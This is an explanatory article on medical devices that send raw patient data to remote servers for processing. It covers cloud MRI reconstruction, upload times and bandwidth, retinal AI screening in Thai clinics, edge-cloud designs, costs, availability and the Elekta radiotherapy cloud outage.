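# Medical devices that depend on remote servers to process patient data: safety, reliability and privacy

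## What leaves the device and what comes back

Some medical devices, including some MRI scanners, X-ray systems and heart monitors, no longer produce their own results. They record signals from the patient and send them over a network to a server, where software, often AI, turns them into the image or report that a clinician reads. Raw data are the measurements a device records, before any software has computed an image or result from them. Remote processing is computation on a server outside the clinic, and local processing is computation on the device itself or on a computer in the same building. Remote processing lets a small or cheap device deliver results that its own electronics could not compute in a useful time. But the clinic then depends on a network link and on a computer it does not own, whose software can change while the device stays the same.

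*In-vivo imaging with a low-cost MRI scanner and cloud data processing* (Guallart-Naval, Asiimwe and colleagues, 2025) describes a brain scan at Mbarara University of Science and Technology in Uganda. The subject lies with their head inside an array of permanent magnets. For 33 minutes, the scanner sends radio pulses into the head and records the faint signals that return. The control computer sends these signals over the internet to a server with a GPU, a processor that does many calculations at once. The server computes 24 image slices, correcting for unevenness in the magnetic field, and the slices appear on the operator's screen in near real time.

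The file that leaves the scanner contains raw signal rather than a picture. ISMRMRD's *Message Types* specifies MRD, an open format for MRI raw data. The format has a text header that describes the scan, followed by one message for each readout, which is a short burst of recorded signal. Each message has a 340-byte header and then 8 bytes for every sample on every receive channel. The Mbarara scan has about 2,400 readouts of 100 samples, each recorded seven times to average out noise. With one receive channel, that makes roughly 19 MB if the file keeps every repeat. The finished slices, at two bytes per point, take up half a megabyte, so nearly all the traffic runs from the clinic to the server. Hospital scanners produce far more data. One fully sampled brain scan with 20 channels and a grid of 256 × 256 × 192 points would fill about 2 GB.

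### From k-space to a picture

A radio pulse tips the magnetisation of the hydrogen nuclei in the body away from the direction of the magnet's field. The magnetisation then rotates around that direction at a frequency proportional to the field, and induces a voltage in a coil around the head. Because that voltage alone doesn't show where the signal came from, the scanner adds gradient fields, which make the total field slightly stronger on one side of the head than on the other, so that signals from different places drift out of phase. Each sample of the voltage is a sum of the signals from the whole head, weighted by a wave that rises and falls from one side to the other. The next sample uses a wave with a different spacing or direction.

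These samples make up k-space, the raw data of an MRI scan. *MRIO*, a formal vocabulary for MRI data, defines them as values that encode spatial frequencies and classes them as unsuitable for clinical use. Each sample contributes to the whole image rather than to one point in the head, so losing a few spreads stripes or blur across the whole image.

Engineers write the measurement as

y = Ax + n

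Here x is the unknown image of the patient, a list of brightness values. A is the encoding, which describes how the scanner mixes those values into measurements. n is the noise, and y is the raw data. Reconstruction is the computation that recovers x from y.

Suppose an image has only two points, with true values 5 and 3, and the scanner measures their sum, 8, and then their difference, 2. Half of 8 + 2 gives back the 5, and half of 8 − 2 gives back the 3. If noise raises the second measurement from 2 to 3, the same calculation gives 5.5 and 2.5, so one bad measurement makes both points wrong. A real scan has hundreds of thousands of points, and the scanner measures waves instead of plain sums and differences. If it has sampled those waves on a complete and regular grid, a modest computer can undo A in one pass with an inverse Fourier transform, the standard method for turning a set of wave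 strengths back into a picture.

Tamir, Blumenthal and colleagues (2025), in *MRI acquisition and reconstruction cookbook*, give the full expression for one receive coil:

y(k) = ∫ x(r) c(r) e^(−2πi k·r) dr + n

where r is a position in the body, c(r) is the coil's sensitivity there, and k is the spatial frequency that the gradients have selected. In matrix form, A = PFC: multiply the image by the coil sensitivities (C), take the Fourier transform (F), and keep only the samples that the scanner actually took (P).

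Scanners often skip samples to save time, and then many different images fit the same data. The software has to choose among them, usually by searching for the image that minimises

‖y − Ax‖² + R(x)

The first term grows when an image doesn't match the measurements, and R grows when an image looks improbable. Most deep-learning methods replace a hand-written R with a neural network that has learned from earlier scans what images usually look like. Any part of the image that the measurements don't determine therefore comes from assumptions if R is hand-written, or from what the network learned from other people's scans.

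Reconstruction settings also affect the image, so whoever controls the software can change the result without touching the scanner. Tamir and colleagues took one brain scan, kept about a quarter of its k-space data, and reconstructed it several times while changing details that published papers tend to omit, such as the number of iterations (50 instead of 300). These changes altered the image about as much as discarding the rest of the data had.

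### Why makers move the work off the device

The Mbarara scanner cost about $30,000, and its magnet weighs less than 100 kg. A team assembled it on site in 2023, and the first image, of a bell pepper, took hours. The field is 46 millitesla (mT), about a thirtieth of the 1.5 tesla common in hospitals. A weak field gives a weak signal, and cheap electronics add noise to it. After the team rebuilt the grounding and shielding, the noise was about three times the minimum set by heat in the receiver. Cutting noise to a third by averaging takes nine times as long, so Guallart-Naval and colleagues estimate that an ideal receiver on a quiet power supply could make comparable images in a ninth of the time.

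The magnetic field is also uneven, varying by about 4,700 parts per million over a sphere 20 cm wide, which spreads the signal over about 9 kHz. Frequency determines position in the image, so tissue appears in the wrong place if its signal has the wrong frequency. In the 33-minute scan, each image point along the readout spans 166 Hz, so an error of 1 kHz shifts tissue by six points, or roughly a centimetre.

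To correct for an uneven field, the software needs a map of the real field, which it builds into A before solving the equation. It then can't use the fast Fourier transform, which makes ordinary reconstruction fast by reusing the same coefficients across the image, because an uneven field gives every point its own coefficients. In *A fully open-source framework for streaming and cloud-processing*, Guallart-Naval, Stairs and colleagues (2026) ran one such correction in 85 minutes on a scanner's control computer and in 21 seconds on a remote GPU, including transfer time.

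A server can move misplaced signal back to its correct position, but it cannot restore signal from parts of the head that the scanner did not excite. The radio amplifier in Mbarara delivers 1 watt, compared with 250 to 1,000 watts in partner laboratories. Its pulses cover only about 2 kHz of the 9 kHz range, so part of the head gives no signal and the front of the brain appears dark in the image.

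The Mbarara scanner is a research system. Its images show recognisable anatomy in two standard contrasts, and its builders say the next steps towards clinical use are stable power and local training. They did not test whether doctors would reach the right diagnosis from these images.

Makers of hospital scanners have a different reason to look outside the scanner for computing power. They must specify and test a scanner's computer years before the scanner reaches a customer, and the Department of Health and Human Services' *System and apparatus for real-time processing of medical imaging raw data*, a US government patent, describes that hardware as obsolete before it is installed. Microsoft's *Connected Imaging Instrument*, a project page, adds that hospitals usually discard the raw data for lack of storage and computing power, so they can't reprocess it later with a better method. Both documents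 come from parties with a stake in cloud computing, and a more powerful computer near the scanner would solve much of the problem they describe.

### Tyger and MaRGE, step by step

Tyger is Microsoft's open-source framework for processing signals on a remote computer. MaRGE is an open-source program with which operators run low-field scanners: it sets up the scan, collects the data and displays the image. Guallart-Naval and colleagues joined the two and tried the result on a 90 mT portable scanner in Valencia, with a GPU in a French data centre. A scan then goes through these steps:

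1. The operator logs in to Tyger from within MaRGE and picks a processing pipeline, such as distortion correction, in the window that also sets up the scan.
2. After the scan, MaRGE converts its own raw data file into the MRD format on the control computer.
3. MaRGE writes a short text file in a format called YAML. This configuration file names the pipeline and its inputs, for example a field map.
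4. Tyger sends the data to the server. According to Microsoft's *What is Tyger?*, it cuts the stream into numbered blocks, uploads several at once over an encrypted connection, and tries again when the network fails.
5. The server starts a container, which is a packaged program with everything it needs to run. In the cloud the server fetches the container from a public registry; on a private machine the owner can install it beforehand. The program reads the raw data at one end and writes images at the other.
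6. Tyger streams the images back, and MaRGE shows them as part of the normal scan output. The operator can start the next scan in the meantime.

The scanner needs no information about what the container does. A developer can write the program in any language, try it on a laptop and then run the same package in a data centre. Easterbrook and Rosenberg say in their Microsoft Research talk, *Accelerating MRI image reconstruction with Tyger*, that this cuts the time needed to test a new method from weeks to minutes, because nobody has to install code on the scanner first. It also means that a few words in a configuration file determine how a patient's raw data become an image.

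Tyger can process data as they arrive, but the link with MaRGE does not yet use this ability, and Guallart-Naval and colleagues list reconstruction during the scan as future work. They tested three pipelines: distortion correction, noise removal by a neural network, and reconstruction of scans whose samples do not lie on a regular grid. They used phantoms (objects of known shape and content) and a few volunteers, and the noise-removal network was trained only on high-field scans. Three of the authors work at Microsoft Research. The tests establish that the chain runs from end to end, but not whether its images are fit for diagnosis.

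### From Gadgetron to Cloud-MRI

Remote reconstruction is older than Tyger. *Gadgetron* (Hansen and Sørensen, 2013) describes an open framework in which raw data pass through a chain of small modules to become a finished image. At first, remote reconstruction used a single computer separate from the scanner. In *High spatial and temporal resolution retrospective cine cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, a study of heart imaging, a powerful PC received each readout as the scanner produced it and needed 80 to 120 seconds per slice. It first sent back a quick, rougher image so that staff had something to look at.

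The next step was to rent computers by the hour. *Distributed Computing on Gadgetron* (Xue, Kellman and colleagues, 2014) describes spreading one job over 19 machines in Amazon's cloud. The team scanned nine slices of a volunteer's beating heart, which took 22.6 seconds, and had every image back at the scanner 52.6 seconds after the scan began. The computation took 48.9 seconds, mostly during the scan or directly after it, compared with 427.9 seconds on a single machine. Under the government patent on this system, if a cloud machine drops out, the computer that hands out the work keeps a list of unfinished jobs and does them itself.

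In *Improved workflow for quantification of left ventricular volumes and mass*, another heart study done in patients, staff started seven to ten Amazon machines with one mouse click as each scan began. Running them cost $6.10 to $8.80 an hour. The hospital later upgraded its own computers and used five of those as well. Reconstruction took about the same time either way, so for that task the gain came from having enough processors, and their location made little difference.

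Michael Hansen co-wrote Gadgetron, then moved to Microsoft and later worked on Tyger. Ridley's *Cloud computing poised to bolster clinical, research MRI* reports that Hansen named three remaining obstacles at a 2021 conference: scanner makers' proprietary data formats, bandwidth, and uncertainty about when raw data can identify a patient. The MRD format addresses the problem of proprietary formats.

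*Cloud-Magnetic Resonance Imaging System* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea from single scanners to whole health systems. Scanners of every make would send raw k-space data to shared cloud servers or to smaller servers near the hospital. These servers would reconstruct the images, store the raw data for decades and train neural networks. Radiologists would read the results in a browser. The first of the plan's four generations exists as a Xiamen University website where users upload k-space data and get images back. Much of the rest is forecast, including quantum storage and 6G, a mobile standard still in development.

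Its cost and speed comparison gives 816 seconds as the time to move 10 GB over today's network at 100 megabytes per second, but the transfer would take 100 seconds at that rate. A time of 816 seconds is roughly what 100 megabits per second would give, which is an eighth of the stated speed.

Work on ordinary hospital scanners has gone further in practice. *From Offline to Inline Without Pain* (Ning, Brackenier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built on Gadgetron, that sent raw data from Siemens scanners to an external server while the scanner kept working. The scanner still made its own image for early review, and a dummy scan lasting under five seconds later retrieved the improved one. Over a year, the images came back in 99% of 480 research examinations. Siemens, Philips and GE now offer their own ways to connect outside reconstruction software. Siemens Healthineers is also working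 with Microsoft to bring Tyger to its scanners, and customers can currently evaluate a work-in-progress package.

### What the clinic keeps when the server is silent

A device depends most on its server when it sends out raw data and gets back the first readable image. The Nanox.ARC, an X-ray system that builds slices from pictures taken at several angles, can work this way. Its buyer chooses between local reconstruction and the maker's cloud, according to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance summary republished by Innolitics, a consultancy. A clinic that has only the cloud version cannot turn its measurements into readable images while the connection is down.

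Other software improves finished images. SwiftMR, from the company AIRS Medical, takes MRI images from the scanner or the hospital's archive in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, then reduces their noise, sharpens them and sends them back, according to its Innolitics entry. AuntMinnie's *AIRS Medical's SwiftMR cleared to work alongside OEM AI tools* reports the company's count of more than 1,700 sites using it. A buyer should ask where the software will run, because this description fits both an on-site computer and a rented server. If the enhancement fails, the original image is still available, but it may be poor. AIRS Medical promotes SwiftMR as a way to shorten scans, giving the example of a routine brain examination that takes 9 minutes instead of 15, and a clinic that has relied on the software to shorten its scans has noisier originals.

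A central analysis service returns information that the clinic did not have before. HeartFlow Analysis takes CT images of the heart from a hospital, builds a 3D model of the coronary arteries, simulates the blood flow and returns numbers that help a doctor judge whether a narrowing matters. Innolitics' *HeartFlow Analysis* records its latest clearance, in July 2025. People also take part in the work, and Heartflow's financial results for 2025 mention hiring and training staff for a "production team". If the service stops, the hospital keeps its CT images but cannot repeat the calculation. ECG patches that report to a monitoring centre, such as those in Philips's service, work the same way, with the added difficulty that the patient may be at home and the result urgent.

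One device can combine several of these arrangements. On the Valencia scanner, MaRGE computes a plain Fourier image locally for most scans and shows the server's corrected version next to it, so the operator still has the uncorrected image if the connection is lost. For scans that sample k-space along radial lines, the local panel stays empty, and the operator sees an image during the examination only if the server returns one. A buyer therefore has to ask how each type of scan the clinic intends to use depends on the server.

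## Choosing where each processing step runs

A scan goes through several computations before a doctor reads it, and they don't all have to run in the same place. Computing a rough image takes a small processor a moment, while correcting distortion can occupy the same processor for more than an hour. A designer or buyer therefore has to choose a location for each step. The comparison starts from turnaround time, the time from the end of the scan to the display of the processed result. For a remote step it is

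T_remote = D/U + W + C_remote + R/V

D is the size of the data leaving the clinic, and U is the upload speed. W is the time spent waiting for the server to accept the job, load the program and finish other clinics' work. C_remote is the computation time on the server. R is the size of the result, and V is the download speed. R/V is usually small because finished images are far smaller than raw data. For a local step, turnaround is little more than C_local, the computation time on a machine in the building.

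Software shows file sizes in bytes, but network companies sell speed in bits per second. A byte has 8 bits, so a 10 MB file takes 8 seconds to send at 10 Mbit/s.

The clinic then compares both times with the clinical deadline, the latest time the result can still change what happens to the patient. If only one option meets the deadline, the clinic should choose it. If both do, extra speed adds little, and the clinic should choose based on cost, reliability and privacy.

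### A server GPU against the scanner's own computer

Guallart-Naval and colleagues timed two reconstructions for the portable scanner in Valencia, running each one remotely and on the scanner's control computer. The distortion correction already mentioned took 21 seconds remotely and 85 minutes on the control computer, using data from a phantom scan that had lasted 4.4 minutes.

The other was a 13.5-minute scan of a volunteer's knee that sampled k-space along radial lines. The software starts from a trial image, calculates what the scanner would have measured from it, compares that with the real measurements, adjusts the image and repeats. This took the server 204 seconds and the control computer 19 hours and 49 minutes.

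With gaps this wide, the speed of the link hardly matters. If the phantom scan had produced a 32 MB file, the remote route would still have been faster on any link above about 0.05 Mbit/s, roughly the speed of a 1990s telephone modem.

But the experiment changed both the processor and its location. The server had an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. The control computer was a small industrial PC with a laptop-class Intel i5 processor and 16 GB of memory, and the paper lists no GPU for it. The experiment did not test a GPU next to the scanner. If a desktop GPU ran ten times slower than the A100, it would correct the distortion in about three and a half minutes, which is fast enough for most purposes. It would take about 34 minutes to process the radial knee scan, which is too long for a patient to wait for a first look at the image. The results therefore strongly support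 using a GPU, but they provide much weaker support for putting it in another country.

Some jobs are slow even on the server. Noise removal took 266 seconds for a detailed knee scan, and noise removal followed by distortion correction took 80 and 84 seconds for two brain scans. Each scan had lasted between 16 and 19 minutes, so the server finished processing one long before the scanner could deliver the next.

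### Sending 32 MB from Uganda to France

The same paper reports a separate test of the link. The team sent 32 MB files, a typical size for a low-field brain scan, from Uganda to the data centre in France. They used the Wi-Fi at Mbarara University and two kinds of mobile connection, each over network paths through South Africa, Israel and Spain. A household Wi-Fi connection in Spain was the reference. The table shows the speeds calculated from the transfer times, and how long a 3.2 GB file would take at each speed.

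| Connection | Time for 32 MB | Speed | Time for 3.2 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, Wi-Fi | 7–8 s | 32–37 Mbit/s | 12–13 min |
| Uganda, 4G | 16–19 s | 13–16 Mbit/s | 27–32 min |
| Uganda, 3G | 76–107 s | 2.4–3.4 Mbit/s | 2–3 hours |
| Spain, household Wi-Fi | 1–2 s | 128–256 Mbit/s | 2–3 min |

Eight of the nine Ugandan combinations worked. The 3G connection through Spain failed in repeated attempts, so it is missing from the table. Guallart-Naval and colleagues' claim in their discussion that cloud processing "remained feasible in all tested scenarios" is therefore too broad.

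An ordinary computer, not the scanner, sent these files, and no reconstruction followed. The computation times come from a separate experiment in Valencia. Adding the times from the two experiments suggests that a brain scan from Uganda would come back in about 100 seconds over 4G and about three minutes over 3G. This is an estimate because the paper reports no timing for the whole process from Uganda.

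It also gives only one time per combination, but a clinic's connection may be slower on a busy morning. Health workers in Ghana reported in *Challenges Associated With the Use of Electronic Health Record Systems* that the internet was hard to reach during the day in some facilities, and that a few facilities could use it only at night. A buyer should send files of the real size from the real device throughout the working day for at least a week, and plan around the slow results rather than the average.

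### A hospital scan is a hundred times larger

Hospital scanners listen with many receive coils at once, and each coil adds its own copy of the data. A fully sampled brain scan with 32 coils on a grid of 256 × 256 × 192 points, at 8 bytes per sample, produces

32 × 256 × 256 × 192 × 8 bytes ≈ 3.2 GB

At 20 Mbit/s, the upload alone takes about 21 minutes. Most of the delay comes from this transfer, so a faster server would not help. For the low-field scanner, computation caused most of the delay and data transfer added little.

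The clinic can shrink the file before sending it. If the scanner skips three quarters of the samples, as many fast scans do, 0.8 GB remains and the upload takes about five minutes. Software on site can also merge the 32 coil channels into about eight, usually with little loss, which cuts the upload to 80 seconds. Merging takes little computation and belongs near the scanner. It also discards information, so a hospital that may want to reprocess the scan later should keep the original file.

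In *Cloud Computing Service Enabler for MR Workflows Based on Fluwiz*, Kumaran, Reddy and colleagues used a simpler method. They compressed raw data from a 1.5 tesla GE scanner into zip files and sent them to Amazon's cloud through a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. They say the design suits slow and unstable connections but report no transfer times. Zip compression loses no data, but it relies on repeated patterns, which noise lacks. Raw MRI data contain a lot of noise, so the files may not shrink much.

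Another way to hide the upload delay is to start sending data during the scan. Then only the data still unsent when the scan ends adds to the turnaround time. A 32 MB file spread over a 19-minute scan needs about 0.2 Mbit/s, which even the 3G links in the table could carry. The 3.2 GB file spread over a five-minute scan needs 86 Mbit/s, far more than any of the Ugandan connections provided.

### How long the patient can wait

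In most examinations, the first deadline for producing an image is when the patient leaves. If the patient moved or the coil was badly placed, the operator can repeat the scan at once, but only after seeing an image. A rough local image is often enough to reveal movement, but the radial knee scan had none. A patient can stay in position for the extra 204 seconds the server takes, but not for the 20 hours the control computer would take, so the scan was practical on that computer only with remote processing.

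A poor link does much less harm when the answer can wait. *Establishment of a cardiac telehealth program to support cardiovascular diagnosis and care* describes heart ultrasound recordings that staff in Gulu, Uganda, sent to doctors in Kampala. Each patient's study was 80 to 125 MB. The day's studies went out overnight, in one to six hours, and an interrupted upload resumed where it had stopped. The median turnaround was seven days, so the upload was only a small part of the wait. A faster link would have changed little for these patients, except that staff might have learned of a bad recording before the patient left.

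Stroke patients have much less time. Hospitals commonly aim to start clot-dissolving treatment within an hour of a patient's arrival, and doctors must first check a brain image for bleeding. A 21-minute upload would take about a third of that hour. The brain scans on the Mbarara scanner took even longer, 30 to 44 minutes, so speeding up the scan would help a stroke patient there more than any change to the server.

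Real-time guidance has even stricter requirements. If a doctor steers a catheter by watching five images a second, the system has 200 milliseconds to produce each one. A round trip from Uganda to France by way of South Africa covers more than 20,000 km, which takes a signal more than 100 milliseconds in optical fibre, not counting computation. A brief interruption of the link would also freeze the picture while the catheter was moving. Images for this kind of work should therefore be reconstructed beside the scanner.

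Upload delays can also affect the next patient. The operator of the Valencia scanner can start a new scan while the previous one is uploading, and Guallart-Naval and colleagues found that the scanner did not stand idle. But uploads fall behind if each file doesn't finish uploading before the next one is ready. If a hospital scans a patient every half hour and produces four 3.2 GB files each time, uploading each patient's files at 20 Mbit/s takes 86 minutes. After eight patients, or four hours of scanning, the uploads are more than seven hours behind.

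### Retinal screening in eleven Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how such delays affect clinics. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics that used a Google system to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A nurse photographed the patient's eyes, the clinic uploaded the photographs to a server, and a neural network there was used to assess whether the patient should see a specialist.

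Previously, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an eye doctor in batches covering several weeks. Beede and colleagues found that answers typically came one to two weeks later. An MIT Technology Review article, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, reports that the whole process took up to ten weeks and that the new system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

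The link was often too slow for that. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, and the connection sometimes failed. Junsawang, Techasen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced rapid diagnostic testing platform for mass opisthorchiasis screening*, report that the clinics saw between 30 and 200 patients on a screening day. If staff took one photograph of each eye and uploaded the images one at a time, the uploads for 200 patients would take about seven to ten hours.

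One nurse in the MIT Technology Review article blamed slow internet for a morning when the clinic screened ten patients in two hours. That is 12 minutes per patient, but two uploads would take only two or three minutes, so something else was probably slowing the clinic as well. Rejected photographs may have contributed. According to the article, the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to judge. Nurses were working fast, often in bad light, and some spent time retaking or editing rejected images. Patients whose photographs failed had to visit a specialist on another day.

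The clinic uploaded each photograph before the software processed it, so a nurse on a slow link could wait more than a minute to learn that a picture was unusable. Checking sharpness and exposure takes far less computing power than assessing disease. A small program on the camera's computer could run these checks while the patient is still there, and the clinic would not spend time uploading pictures that the server would reject.

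The new system also promised patients an answer during the visit, so people who had been waiting since six in the morning noticed even short delays in sending images. Such delays had gone unnoticed when answers took weeks. An answer that evening would still have been much better for their eyesight than one after ten weeks. A clinic with a weak internet connection could photograph everyone, upload the images during the day and contact those who need a specialist, though some of them might not come back.

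*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial, overlapping with the fieldwork, that analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system caught 91.4% of those with sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its images, so accuracy was not the main difficulty. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a comment on the trial, lists slow internet among the practical problems that still had no validated solution. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician puts the share of images rejected in the trial at 8% to 39%.

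Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that Google changed the procedure for rejected photographs so that eye specialists would review them before anyone sent the patient elsewhere. This spares some patients a journey but does not improve the upload.

The system has since screened more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. In Thailand, Google (2025) announced a programme with the company Perceptra to screen a million people over ten years. Google Research says that patients now get a diagnosis in "as little as two minutes", but a clinic with a weak connection needs to know the longest a diagnosis could take.

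Another cloud service in Thailand, built by Junsawang and colleagues, reads phone photographs of a urine test strip for liver fluke, a parasite that can cause bile duct cancer. These photographs are easy to send, and the service has processed more than 100,000 samples.

### Putting a GPU closer to the patient

Makers of hospital scanners now build GPUs into the reconstruction computer, and companies such as GE HealthCare and Siemens Healthineers run their own deep-learning reconstruction there. This is the simplest arrangement for the buyer because no file leaves the room, but the hardware ages with the scanner. Kumaran and colleagues, several of whom work at GE HealthCare, write that AI methods have put a growing load on the limited computers in MRI scanners, and they propose using the cloud to avoid adding hardware at each site.

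Engineers have also proposed more powerful control computers for low-field scanners. Guallart-Naval and colleagues object that these need specialised parts and make a cheap scanner more complicated and expensive.

A hospital can instead put a GPU server in its own building and share it among several scanners. On a wired network at 1 Gbit/s, the 3.2 GB scan transfers in 26 seconds, compared with 21 minutes over the 20 Mbit/s internet link. The software needs little change, because Tyger also runs on privately owned GPU servers. In the hospital heart study described earlier, processing was about as fast on five of the hospital's own computers as on Amazon's. An on-site server also keeps working when the internet connection fails.

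A local server still needs electricity and someone to repair it. Guallart-Naval and colleagues ran a scanner of the Valencia type from a commercial battery system, which supplied just under 600 watts for about nine hours. A GPU computer drawing another 300 watts throughout would cut the running time to about six hours. Repairs can take longer than planned. When a diode worth a few cents failed in the Mbarara scanner, no local supplier had the right part, and the team had to wait for an inferior one that cost more. A failed GPU could put a local server out of action for weeks, whereas a cloud provider would move the job to another machine.

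### A small model on site and a large one on the server

Sometimes a smaller program can do enough of the processing locally that only some images need to go to a remote server. Doshi and Shah (2026), in *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, tested this approach on 733 retinal photographs from a public collection. A small neural network on an ordinary processor first checks each photograph for disease that needs a specialist. Only the photographs it flags go to a much larger network in the cloud, which grades the disease as moderate, severe or proliferative, the most advanced stage.

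The small network needed about 25 milliseconds per image on a workstation. A clinic's computer might be many times slower and still finish long before a 60-second upload. The network flagged 295 of the 298 images from patients who needed referral, and it wrongly flagged 68 of the other 435. The clinic would therefore send 363 images to the cloud, about half of the total. The amount of data sent fell by less, 35%, because the flagged images had larger files.

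The system needs a rule for cases where the two networks give different results. In one version, the large network's result could change a flagged eye to healthy. The system then graded 80.5% of images correctly, almost as many as the 80.8% when the large network processed every image, but it also cleared 12 diseased eyes that the small network had flagged. In the other version, a flagged eye stayed flagged regardless of the large network's result. The share of correct grades fell to 77.5%, and the only diseased eyes missed were the original three.

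| | Images sent to cloud | Correct grade | Missed referrals (of 298) | False alarms (of 435) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | 100% | 80.8% | 12 | 35 |
| Cloud may overrule | 49.5% | 80.5% | 15 | 34 |
| Flag always stands | 49.5% | 77.5% | 3 | 68 |

In the second version, the small network alone decides who needs a specialist, and the server only grades how advanced the disease is. A nurse can therefore tell the patient about the referral straight away, even if the connection is down, and the grade can follow later. However, this version produces about twice as many unnecessary referrals as using the cloud alone.

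How much a clinic saves depends on how many of its patients are ill. If p is the share who need referral, S the share of those that the small network catches and C the share of healthy eyes it correctly clears, then the share of images that go to the cloud is

X = Sp + (1 − C)(1 − p)

In the test collection, p was 41%, far higher than in most screening programmes. Retinal Physician gives 12.2% for England. At that rate, X would be about 26% with the same network, so about three quarters of the images would not need to be uploaded.

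All of these results come from stored photographs, with no patients waiting and no real network connection. Doshi and Shah warn that the threshold they chose may not suit other cameras or populations, and that the system needs outside testing before clinical use. A clinic that adopts the design should regularly send a sample of the cleared images to a human reader, because otherwise nobody will find the cases that the small network misses.

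### What each arrangement costs

Using the cloud saves a clinic from buying a GPU, but the subscription may also be too expensive. Guallart-Naval and colleagues, the Mbarara team, write that powerful workstations and GPUs are hard to get in places like Mbarara, and that cloud subscriptions are often unaffordable there too. The team included Microsoft researchers, and the later Valencia experiments used the cloud through a Microsoft evaluation programme. Neither paper gives a price per scan, so a clinic cannot estimate its own costs from their results.

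Whether a cloud GPU is cheaper than a local workstation depends on how the provider bills. As a rough example, suppose a cloud GPU rents for $4 an hour, and a workstation with a slower but adequate GPU costs $6,000 and lasts five years, or $1,200 a year before electricity and repairs. Ten brain scans a day, at 84 seconds each, use 14 minutes of cloud GPU time. If the provider charges only for those minutes, the clinic pays about $230 over 250 working days. If the clinic has to pay for a machine that stays on eight hours a day, it pays $8,000 a year, more than a quarter of the price of the $30,000 scanner.

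The buyer's first question about price should be who pays for idle time. A provider can switch the machine off between scans, but then each job has to wait for it to start, which increases W in the turnaround formula. Under a fixed subscription, a clinic with few patients pays as much as a busy one, just as it would for a machine that is always on.

Data charges depend on how much data a device sends. At $2 per gigabyte, a 32 MB scan costs 6 cents to send and a 3.2 GB scan costs more than $6. Keeping half of the photographs on site, as in the retinal test, would save less than $2 per thousand images, so a clinic would adopt that design to shorten the wait rather than to save on data.

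Clinics can also share a GPU without renting one from a cloud company. Ten clinics that each do ten brain scans a day would use one GPU for less than two and a half hours a day. A regional hospital could run it for all of them at a hardware cost of about $120 per clinic per year, if the slower GPU took no more than three times as long per scan and the clinics could connect to it.

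## Preparing for lost connections and failed servers

The turnaround times in the previous section assume that everything works. A remotely processed image comes back only if the clinic's electricity and local network, the internet provider, the cloud region (a group of data centres that a cloud provider runs in one area), the login service and the maker's application all work at the same time.

Availability is the fraction of time in which a system can do its job. If the parts fail independently, the availability of the whole chain is the product of theirs:

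A = A_clinic × A_internet × A_cloud × A_application

The values in this table are illustrative. Power and local network count as one part, and the login service counts towards the maker's application.

| Part | Availability | Hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's power and local network | 98% | 175 |
| Internet provider | 99% | 88 |
| Cloud region | 99.95% | 4 |
| Maker's application and login | 99.5% | 44 |
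| Whole chain | 96.5% | 308 |

The cloud region causes only about four hours of downtime a year at this clinic, so paying for a better one would hardly help. A battery that raised the first figure to 99.9% would prevent about 164 hours of downtime a year, and a second, independent internet link with the same availability as the first would prevent about 85.

Failures are often not independent. A power cut in the district may stop the scanner and the nearest mobile phone mast at the same time. The lost hours then overlap, so the chain's total downtime is lower than if the failures were independent, though never below the 175 hours lost by its least reliable part. Overlap also makes backups less effective. Two independent links that each work 99% of the time are both down for less than an hour a year, but if both run through the same cable or mast, the second link adds almost no protection.

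A yearly percentage also doesn't show how long each failure lasts. The 308 hours could be a single outage of nearly 13 days, or thousands of short ones. If the power failed twice a day at random, for two minutes each time, availability would still be 99.7%, but about one in 22 of the 33-minute brain scans would be interrupted. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of failures and the length of the longest, as well as the percentage.

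### Power cuts in Mbarara

Guallart-Naval and colleagues logged power cuts at Mbarara University for two weeks and described both long outages and short blackouts as frequent. The campus has a diesel generator, but the cuts still stopped the scanner and occasionally corrupted a scan in progress.

The team also had an uninterruptible power supply, a battery that takes over immediately when mains power fails. It could run the scanner for only about two minutes, which might be long enough for a generator to start but not to finish a scan. The larger battery system that ran a similar scanner for nine hours would last a working day and can recharge without interrupting the scanner.

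A battery can also improve the images. When the team disconnected the scanner from the mains, the noise fell to about twice the minimum set by heat, which showed that the grid was a major source of noise. The router needs battery power too, or the scanner can finish a scan during a power cut but cannot send the data.

### When Elekta's cloud went down

Radiotherapy patients usually receive radiation in daily sessions over several weeks. A record-and-verify system stores each patient's plan, checks the treatment machine's settings against it and records the dose delivered. Elekta, a Swedish maker of radiotherapy equipment, offers one such system, Mosaiq, as a cloud service.

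In April 2021, attackers broke into that cloud. Yale Daily News' *YNHHS pauses radiotherapy treatment for six days after software breach* reports that Elekta shut the software down on 20 April to stop the attack from spreading to its customers. Yale New Haven Health paused treatment for about 200 patients for six days, and the newspaper reports that 170 other US hospitals and health systems were affected.

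*Are you ready for a cyberattack?* (Pinkham, Sala and colleagues, 2021) describes an unnamed department that treated about 260 patients a day on 12 machines at six sites. All six sites stopped treating patients after a cyberattack because the records were in the cloud, even though the attack did not affect the machines, the planning software or the hospital's own network.

Two days later, the department began moving patients from its three Elekta machines to a nearby hospital with a matching machine. Its nine Varian machines could load a treatment plan from a file, so staff began using them that way, with a checklist and a paper chart for each patient in place of the automatic checks. Elekta had promised to restore the service on the fifth day, but that day it told the department to expect at least another week. The department then built its own Mosaiq server. The Elekta machines were ready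 to treat patients again on day 13, and all the Varian machines were connected to the new server by day 20. Some patients finished their treatment under the paper system, the last on day 57.

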